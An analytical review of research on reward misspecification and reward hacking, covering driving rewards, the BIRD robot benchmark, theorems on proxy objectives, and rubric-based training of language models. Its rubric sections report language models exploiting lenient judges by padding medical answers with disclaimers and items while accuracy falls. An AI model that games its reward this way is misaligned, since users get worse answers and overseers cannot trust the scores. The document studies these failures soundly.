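Experiments that change the reward but keep the task fixed give better evidence. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared a popular reward called Roach with a simpler one of their own. Roach adds separate terms for speed, position and direction, each based on hand-written rules about how the car should drive. The simpler reward is the percentage of the route the car completes, reduced by penalty factors for offences such as speeding, and a collision ends the episode.

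The complex reward had a loophole. A car waiting at a red light earns points because zero is the right speed there, and red lights in the simulator last much longer than green ones. Some cars therefore learned to wait through the green light for the next red. Many of them later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching green lights.

The reward that produced the better driver depended on the mini-batch size, which is the number of samples used in each policy update. The scores below combine route completion with penalties for infractions, and higher is better.

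| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, cars trained on Roach got stuck not driving on many routes. Jaeger and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve although much better policies exist. The many terms of the complex reward helped cause this failure, which is one of learning rather than specification.

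The simpler reward still fails the crash test. A whole route is worth 100 points and a collision subtracts 1, so a car that crashes halfway scores about 49, more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty small so that, early in training, a car that crashes often still scores higher by driving than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues had anticipated this argument and suggested starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

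Simple rewards also leave things out. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained some cars on a reward that covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. That reward needed almost no tuning, but it ignores comfort and keeping to the lane. Their more complex reward has ten adjustable weights, which they use to produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. They grade the cars with a separate score that falls to zero if a car crashes or doesn't reach its goal. A car therefore can't offset a crash with points earned elsewhere, but one that crashes gets the same score as one that stays parked.

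Many rewards still have the form Knox and colleagues criticised. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards distance and speed at every step and penalises a crash once, so whether it passes depends on its weights and the length of the trip. Rewards that add up over each step can also favour safety. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car keeps receiving but a crashed car does not.

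These rewards offer almost no evidence about context-dependence. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that none of the papers they reviewed adapted its reward to the driving context. Most added their reward terms together, and nine left out comfort.

### Simulated robots and rewards written by language models

Language models can now do the trial and error. A model writes a reward function in Python, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated whether each robot had completed its task. For most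 clips, they also rated whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

The clearest failure came from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. BIRD uses the walking and crawling tasks. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward function supplied with the tasks. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the clips show robots flailing.

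The fault here was in the reference reward that came with HumanoidBench, not in the language models' own rewards. The reference reward multiplies terms for posture, forward speed and low effort. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both received about as much reward as the trained robots.

Human ratings of completion matched the scores much better on some sets of tasks than on others. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the clips by human rating and by score gives the same order. Both averages run from 0 to 1.

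| Tasks | Clips | Correlation (95% interval) | Average score | Average human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World (a robot arm moving objects) | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

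One explanation is that walking is a more complex objective than opening a window. Success at opening a window depends mainly on where the window ends up, while walking, as people understand it, depends on how the whole body moves over time. But the researchers suggest another explanation, that some outcomes are hard to see. A viewer can easily tell whether a window is open, but can't easily judge the speed of a robot with a strange gait or the force of a tool on someone's arm.

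The averages suggest that the two sets of tasks with the lowest correlations have different problems. On Assistax, people's ratings were higher than the score. The arm reached the patient and looked right, but from the camera's distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target, which fits the visibility explanation. On HumanoidBench, people's ratings were much lower than the score, and they reported high confidence in all 73 of their naturalness ratings. They could see the problem, but the reward had no term for it. This fits the complexity explanation better, although nobody had counted the relevant variables of walking before the reward failed.

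The gap between the two correlations, 0.78 and 0.26, is still weak evidence about complexity. They involve different kinds of objective, since Meta-World's score records whether the robot succeeded, while the HumanoidBench score used here is the reference reward itself. Almost all the human ratings on HumanoidBench were also very low, so there was little variation for a score to match. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, compared with ten from Meta-World, and its robots trained with a different learning algorithm. Both raters co-wrote the paper. On clips they both rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness.

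The most harmful example comes from an Assistax task in which a robot was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. The robot pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, and still earned at least 75% of the reference reward. As with the crash penalties, the reward included terms for the relevant variable, here contact force, but still gave a dangerous outcome a high score, so a missing term can't be the whole explanation.

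BIRD also provides a rough test of whether small errors in a reward predict poor performance. The researchers measured how far the model-written rewards were from the reference rewards using EPIC, a distance that ignores certain differences that don't affect the best policy. On Meta-World the average distance was 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But rewards closer to the reference did not produce robots that performed better, and the correlation between distance and performance rank was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo. The researchers measured distance only in situations that a competent robot encounters, so they could have missed errors that matter while a robot is still learning.

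## A recommender with attributes left out of its objective

The driving rewards differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the number of attributes. In a mathematical model, that number can change while everything else stays fixed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents such a model, in which a designer leaves some attributes out of an objective.

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state s lists the level of each. The state's value to the person, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is the resources used minus the resources available. C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum level, b_i. The AI system receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and rises with each of them. The system then gradually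 changes the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

Under Theorem 1, if the world settles at a final state s\*, every omitted attribute k ends at its floor, s\*_k = b_k. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The argument works for any L. The amount of harm depends on how low the floors are.

### Four attributes, two of them named

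Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the attributes to add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

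Suppose the recommender starts with a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget and has a value of 16. The table shows one possible route, where the two named attributes rise together and the two omitted ones fall together.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
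| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At first, value rises with the proxy and reaches 20, the highest this budget allows. It then falls back to its starting level by the time the proxy reaches 14. Value drops by almost 2 more points as the proxy gains its last 0.14 points. Other routes may miss the peak, but they all end at a value of 14.1.

With zero as the floor, a system that optimizes J attributes splits the budget equally among them, so each ends at 10/√J and the final value is 10√J. If three of the four attributes are named, the final value is 17.3. That is below the best possible 20 but above the starting value of 16, so an incomplete proxy can still be an improvement.

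The best value with all L attributes named is 10√L, so the share of value lost is 1 − √(J/L), which depends only on coverage. A proxy loses 29% whether it names one attribute of two or 50 of 100, and 0.5% if it names 99 of 100. At the same coverage, the loss in points grows with L, from 5.9 for two attributes of four to 29.3 for 50 of 100, but the attainable value grows in the same proportion.

If some attributes matter more than others, coverage has to account for their importance. Suppose revenue counts three times as much as each of the other three attributes. A proxy that omits one of the minor attributes then loses 4% of the best value, while one that omits revenue loses 50%, even though both include three of the four attributes. Designers can try to raise coverage by lengthening a checklist or adding software tests, though *SpecBench* (2026) found mixed results when coding agents worked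 with broader tests.

### Attributes that can fall without limit

Theorem 2 covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It concerns the set of states that are both possible and worth at least some amount u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

By the theorem, this set is compact for every u if and only if fully optimizing any incomplete proxy can lead to arbitrarily low value. This second condition means that for any value u, any continuous proxy that rises with each of its J < L attributes, and any omitted attribute k, there is some level B such that full optimization ends with a value of at most u if the floor b_k is below B.

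Compact here means closed and bounded, so no attribute can grow without limit while the state stays possible and acceptable. The proof uses this to show that the proxy has a highest score within the set. From the state with that score, the system can lower attribute k slightly and raise a named attribute, which gives a higher score than any state in the set. A system that optimizes fully must therefore leave the set, and value falls below u.

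The condition fails if attributes trade off at a constant rate. Suppose value is revenue plus diversity, and the two can add up to at most 10. A system that maximizes revenue can then push revenue to 1,000 and diversity to −990, or further, and value stays at 10 because each point of revenue gained offsets a point of diversity lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to rule this out. The value gained per unit of resources has to shrink toward zero as an attribute rises.

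The recommender example doesn't quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, though they say it does. The model requires resource use to rise with every attribute, but squares rise again below zero, so lowering diversity from 0 to −1 uses attention instead of freeing it. The example fits the model only with a floor at zero, and its losses are then limited.

Under a different constraint, losses can grow without bound. Suppose that holding an attribute at level s uses 2^s units of a budget of 128. With four attributes, the best state is 5 for each, worth 20 as before. If the proxy omits only well-being, the system always gains by lowering it further, because each reduction frees a little more budget for the other three attributes. Those three gain at most 1.2 points in total, while overall value falls to about 6 when well-being is −10 and about −84 when it is −100. With 100 attributes and one omitted,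 the other 99 gain at most 1.4 points in total, so a large enough fall in the omitted one still outweighs everything else.

The theorem is about how severe the loss can be. Omitting one attribute can be enough to cause unlimited loss, whether the person cares about two attributes or a million. This requires a fixed proxy, an optimizer that never stops and an attribute with a very low minimum value.

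### Changing the proxy during optimization

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that designers can avoid the loss. They can have the system hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy gives the named attributes their true value, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value. Designers can also update the proxy at regular intervals so that it names the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resources. This works only if the system is slow enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. Otherwise the system might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and in the worst case the best response is to switch it off immediately.

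By combining the two methods, the designer can reach the best possible state while naming only two attributes at a time. For example, the designer could first name revenue and diversity and freeze the other two. The system moves the named pair to 5, and value rises from 16 to 18. Naming engagement and well-being next brings value to 20.

So a short proxy can serve an objective with any number of attributes if people keep revising it. But to choose which two to name, the designer must know how much each attribute currently matters, and the system must avoid affecting a set of attributes that may be large and partly unknown. In this version of the model, more attributes mean more work for the designer.

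### When no proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, or if both rank policies identically.

Two rewards that rank individual feeds in the same order can still disagree about random policies. Suppose a recommender can show one of three feeds. The first scores 10 on both the true reward and the proxy, the second scores 6 on the true reward and 4 on the proxy, and the third scores 0 on both. Both rewards rank the feeds in the same order. But a policy that shows the first feed half the time and the third feed the other half averages 5 on both rewards, which makes it worse than the second feed by the true reward but better by the proxy.

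Such a mixture exists unless the two rewards agree on exactly where every policy falls between the best and the worst. Dropping a term from a reward, or changing one weight slightly, normally breaks that agreement however many terms remain. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because both groups still contain small variations in every direction. This kind of failure is therefore nearly universal and can't become more common as objectives grow more complex.

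The result changes when the system can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of these policies behave differently, there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But most simplifications can still fail. A world with two states and two actions has four nonrandom policies, which form six pairs. For each ranking that a reward can produce, only two of the six pairs can be turned into ties, and only one at a time, without reversing another pair or making the reward constant.

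For finite sets, the number of variables can affect how often proxies fail. Suppose that an objective consists of equally valuable qualities, each either present or absent, and that every combination is possible. As with the cleaning robot's three equally valuable rooms, a proxy that omits one quality never reverses a pair, but one that omits two reverses some pairs. A proxy can therefore name 98 of 100 qualities and still reverse some pairs, although naming one of two is enough to prevent any reversal.

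If designers have an independent 5% chance of overlooking each quality, they omit two or more from 0.7% of objectives with three qualities and from 60% of those with 40. In both cases, average coverage is 95%, and the average loss under the recommender's sum-of-squares limit would be about 3% of the best value. In this calculation, more variables make failure much more frequent but hardly change its relative severity. This result depends heavily on the errors being independent, and they may not be, since designers may take more care over a long list or forget a whole group of related qualities.

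A reversed pair may also be harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters how its proxy ranks that outcome. They suggest that future work count only reversals above a certain size, or weight each reversal by how likely a system is to encounter it.

### Tools that multiply what needs checking

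In the omitted-attribute model, L and J can take any values, so a larger objective doesn't necessarily have lower coverage. For agents with tools, though, Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls toward zero as the number of tools grows if a fixed fraction of all pairs of tools interact, each check uses at least some minimum amount of the evaluation budget, and that budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

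The argument depends on the assumption that a fixed fraction of tool pairs interact. Wang and Huang defend it by arguing that combining tools would be pointless if none of them interacted. But each new tool could interact with only a few others. If every tool interacts with exactly three others, 100 tools give 250 qualities (one per tool and one per interacting pair), compared with 5,050 if every pair interacts. A budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can then keep coverage constant.

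They also consider the objection that a single evaluator could judge the agent's whole performance. They reply that one score carries only one dimension of information, however complex the evaluator is. But in their model, the designer's true objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would divide its effort ideally. The difficulty is making the score accurate. That may well get harder with more tools, but the model doesn't show that it does.

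Wang and Huang also claim that severity grows without bound as tools are added. This part of the proof relies on neglect getting worse as coverage falls, but their earlier result shows only that incomplete evaluation causes some loss.

A simple case of their model shows that the loss can shrink. In the model, the evaluation and the true objective both influence an agent's behaviour, here equally. All qualities matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is fixed. The agent then spends a quarter as much effort on an unchecked quality as on a checked one. The table assumes that every pair of tools interacts and that the budget covers three checks per tool.

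| Tools | Qualities | Checks | Coverage | Share of best value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 55 | 30 | 55% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 210 | 60 | 29% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 300 | 6% | 2.4% |

The loss eventually falls because an agent with very few checked qualities has little to divert its effort toward. With no checks, this agent would follow the true objective and lose nothing. The absolute loss keeps rising with the number of tools, but it approaches a ceiling. Wang and Huang's model excludes agents that optimize only for their evaluation, which would behave very differently.

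They predict that the same model will do worse on qualities nobody evaluates when it is given more tools, but they leave the experiment to future work. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) turned their index of which qualities an agent will neglect into software for examining reward models. Nadaf proposed leaving one quality out of an evaluation, training a model against that evaluation and checking whether the omitted quality declines as predicted, but had not run the test.

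The closest experiments measure something else. *EarthVerse* (2026) gave scientific agents between six and 170 tools. The agents scored 9.8 points lower with all 170 than with six, although the score didn't fall steadily in between. That score covers qualities the benchmark does evaluate, so the drop may only mean agents choose badly among many similar tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lengthened chains of tasks but kept the set of tools fixed. A proper test would also have to separate neglect from the simpler effect of spreading the same effort over more qualities.

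### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

The number of objectives has a more direct effect on how much people and AI systems must communicate. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some of them human, about M tasks. Each task has its own objective, which scores every possible state from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for each task differ by at most a small margin ε.

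Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least a constant times

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Going from ten tasks to 20 doubles this minimum, and going from two agents to four quadruples it. The worst case consists of M separate tasks with nothing in common, so a message about one reveals nothing about the others. Where objectives overlap, agreement on one could make the next cheaper.

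In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". The bound supports this only if the number of separate values is enormous. Multiplying the number of tasks by a hundred raises the minimum a hundredfold, which may be hard to meet but isn't impossible. Nayebi's example of exponential requirements is a world that needs a separate objective for nearly every state.

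The number of relevant variables can matter more than the number of tasks. Nayebi proves a stronger bound for agents that change their beliefs only gradually with each message and first work out a shared starting belief by a particular method. This bound includes a term proportional to D, the number of possible states in a task, times the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. A task that depends on ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 possible states, and one that depends on 30 has more than a billion. Agents that start with the same beliefs avoid this term.

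Nayebi also argues that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces because agents with limited samples will miss rare, harmful states. If one state in a million is dangerous, for example, 100,000 random samples have about a 90% chance of missing it. Nayebi recommends concentrating checks on the states that matter most for safety instead of covering all states equally. But no agent in this framework optimizes a reward, and agents can agree on a mistaken estimate. The theorems therefore establish how much communication or sampling agents need to reach agreement, not how often a proxy fails or how much harm follows. This requirement lowers coverage only if designers' budgets fail to keep up with the number of tasks and states, much as in Wang and Huang's model.

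## Language models trained on checklists of criteria

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could choose how many attributes their recommender's objective named. Rubric-based training provides real objectives whose attributes can be counted. Developers use it for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. For each question they write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A criterion that names something to avoid counts as met when the answer avoids it. The model in training writes several answers to each question and learns to favor the higher-scoring ones.

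Shan and Shao (2026) report in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 have built rubric-like criteria into their training or data pipelines. *Rubricon* (2026) covers four datasets whose expert-written rubrics average between 7.4 and 30.5 criteria.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A bad answer can earn a high score because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the answer meets every criterion in a rubric that leaves something out. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem with an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital.

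Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions. In a sample of 500 questions, the rubrics averaged 26 criteria. Each run used either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three models more capable than either judge (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results.

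Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge errors as the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

In 36% of the errors, the judge gave full credit for meeting only some of a criterion's requirements. A rubric can therefore contain more variables than criteria. But we can't tell whether the judge errs more often on criteria with several requirements without knowing what share of all criteria they make up.

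With the same rubrics, switching to the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall answer quality by 58% in medicine and 81% in science.

But medical answers got worse even with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

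| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The panel's instructions may explain part of this result. Panel members had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. But the trained model's answers also became less accurate, which is a real loss in medical advice.

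Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to the kind of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria for what an answer must contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight, while checks for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of "must contain" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share met for errors and unwanted content slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%, so the system, like the recommender model, did worse on what its objective gave little weight.

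This evidence is only correlational, because no run changed the balance of the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the trained model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Errors and unwanted content make up 22.5% of the weight in those rubrics, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers call the smaller effects consistent with the better balance. But the model never trained on the HealthBench rubrics, and the panel didn't see them when it rated overall quality, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop.

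There is better evidence that criteria about what to avoid help a judge. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compared a judge's choices between sets of search results with 2,000 human choices. With the full rubric, the judge agreed with people 79.3% of the time. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 percentage points, while making all the weights equal lowered it by only 0.3. But removing criteria also shortens the rubric, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of losing negative criteria from the effect of having fewer criteria. An early paper on the method, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), had already recommended including negative criteria for common or serious errors.

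### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Suppose a parent asks about a baby who has a fever and is struggling to breathe. The rubric has three criteria:

- tells the parent to call an ambulance: 5 points
- mentions giving fluids: 3 points
- suggests keeping a record of the baby's temperature: 3 points

An answer that only tells the parent to call an ambulance scores 5/11, or 0.45. An answer that leaves out the ambulance but meets the other two criteria scores 6/11, or 0.55, so the weighted sum ranks the dangerous answer higher. If an answer must meet all three criteria to earn credit, both score 0, and the easy points can't make up for the missing ambulance.

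Giving the ambulance criterion 7 points would also fix this rubric. But with 20 minor criteria worth 3 points each, it would need more than 60. Longer rubrics can therefore make it easier for minor criteria to compensate for a major failure, much as the rewards from longer trips exceeded a fixed crash penalty in the driving example.

An answer that meets all three criteria scores highest under either rule, but the rules differ in how much they reward an improvement during training. Suppose the model always includes the two minor points but mentions the ambulance only 20% of the time. Learning to mention it every time raises the average reward by 0.36 under the weighted sum and by 0.8 under the rule that requires all three criteria.

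*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical questions with rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria. They kept the criteria and the optimizer fixed and changed how the marks were combined into a reward. In one version, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score.

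The researchers measured the results with two scores from HealthBench. The checklist score uses detailed criteria for each question, like those in training. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Each trained model's result in the table is an average of three runs.

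| Reward | Appropriateness | Checklist score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
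| One rewritten group with a failure condition | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Under the weighted sum, the checklist score rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of that loss, and a single overall score recovered 38%. All three rewards used the same list of criteria, so the number of criteria can't explain the difference.

Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, perhaps because answers could still earn too many points from other criteria. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the total. If all criteria started with equal weight, tripling the critical ones would give them only about 38% of the positive points, even after the researchers removed the points for formatting and duplicates. Shorter answers didn't help much either, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

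The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see how the edits changed each reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered either reward by less than one point. Grouping therefore seems to work mainly by no longer rewarding easy points, rather than by penalizing the loss of a critical one.

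Strict all-or-nothing scoring isn't essential, since the rewritten groups reached 36.3 on appropriateness with partial credit, about the same as with strict scoring. Strict scoring can also give every answer in a set the same reward, and a model can't learn from such a set. With a single group, this happened for about two thirds of the sets.

None of the alternatives came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to adding points across groups, but gaps in the rubrics, as Mahmoud and colleagues propose, are a more likely cause. The version with one group lost just as much, even though it has no other groups' points to add.

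The effect also varied by subject. In tests on 200 questions per subject, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Good writing is not a simple objective, so this pattern doesn't fit the idea that more complex objectives fail more. In medicine, the reward for naming an item was 32% of the reward for adding relevant material that nobody had requested. In writing, naming an item earned no detectable reward, but the same was true in science, where appropriateness still fell.

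### Scoring a random part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a new random selection of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a "well-organized" criterion would therefore earn points for it only some of the time.

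The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged their answers during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude peaked at 67.5% and fell 21.5 points by step 600.

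Dropping about half the criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science score peaked at 69.8% and then fell 16.4 points. Over the last 200 steps, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected averaged 29.5%, compared with 37.3% when none were dropped. The benefit was smaller in medicine, where the average score rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. Dropping half the criteria made no difference to the smallest model's score in medicine.

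The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so stopping a run without dropout at its peak would have worked almost as well. Developers would need a stronger judge to know when to stop, and the one used here cost at least 20 times as much per token.

Dropout adds noise, especially for answers that stand out because of a single criterion, but it doesn't make the objective simpler. Every criterion still counts over the course of training, and Yang, Guo and colleagues show that, on average, dropout changes only the scale of the differences between answers' scores, before the training algorithm standardizes them. The same rubric can therefore produce more or less hacking depending on how the model trains on it.

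In medicine, they also tried dropping 20%, 30%, 40% and 60% of the criteria. Late in training, every setting up to 50% did at least as well as no dropout, while 60% did 0.5 points worse. They expected a decline once too few criteria remained to cover all aspects of quality, but with one run per setting, a difference that small could be chance. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because when a criterion is dropped alone, a near-duplicate can keep rewarding the same shortcut.

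### Varying the number of criteria

Duplicate criteria also complicate the most direct test of the effect of the number of criteria. *ARCO* (2026) trained agents to answer questions that require several searches, while a second model wrote criteria for each step and scored the step against them. Separate runs used one, three, five, seven and nine criteria per step. Accuracy was highest with three criteria, at 42.8%. It was lower with five and seven, and only partly recovered with nine. But the nine criteria covered only about three distinct themes on average, so the longer list added few relevant variables. The experiment measured correct answers, not reward hacking, so the lower accuracy could reflect either hacking or poorer learning.

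Other experiments varied the number of criteria but measured only how well a judge matched human preferences. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), going from one criterion to 20 raised agreement from 69.8% to 74.4%, though the first four additions contributed only 0.4 points. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model for writing as many valid criteria as possible. The model wrote more criteria, but they didn't predict users' preferences most accurately. Neither result shows whether a model trained against a longer list would learn to exploit it.

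No published experiment appears to have varied the number of criteria during training and measured the effect on reward hacking. A good experiment would train the same model on, say, 5, 10 and 20 distinct criteria from the same rubrics, with the same judge and amount of training, and then have people rate the answers without seeing the criteria. It would also keep the share of criteria about errors and unwanted content constant, because shortening a rubric might otherwise change that share.

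## Preference data in which the context is missing

A rubric lists its criteria, but most reward models have no such list. Developers learn them from people's choices. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers train a model to give every answer a score *u* that fits many such choices. They usually assume that people choose answer *a* over answer *b* with probability

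e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead in score means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a three-point lead means 95%. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly.

A reward model gives each answer one score, whatever the circumstances. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is judging, which goal they were told to apply, or their mood at the time. The intended ranking of answers changes with this context, whereas in the gridworld a change of layout could make a reward fail without changing the intended objective.

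### What a reward model learns from a mixed group

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model trained on unlimited choices between randomly drawn pairs of answers ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other answers.

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose it can give essay tips, advice on campus visits, or information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. Among the students giving feedback, 80% have high incomes and 20% have low incomes. The values below are invented.

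| Answer | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Pell Grants | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Essay tips beat campus visits every time and Pell Grants 80% of the time, so essay tips rank first. Pell Grants rank last, although they are the best answer on average.

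The choices show the order of each student's preferences but not their strength. If Pell Grants were worth 8 to low-income students instead of 20, every choice would be the same, but essay tips would be the best answer on average and the chatbot would lose nothing by giving them. If Pell Grants were worth 100, the choices would still be the same, but the loss would be 17.8 points per student. Two of the three pairs reverse between the groups in all three cases, so context-dependence is 0.67 whether the loss is zero or 17.8 points.

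Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that also recording how long people take to choose makes the underlying reward identifiable again.

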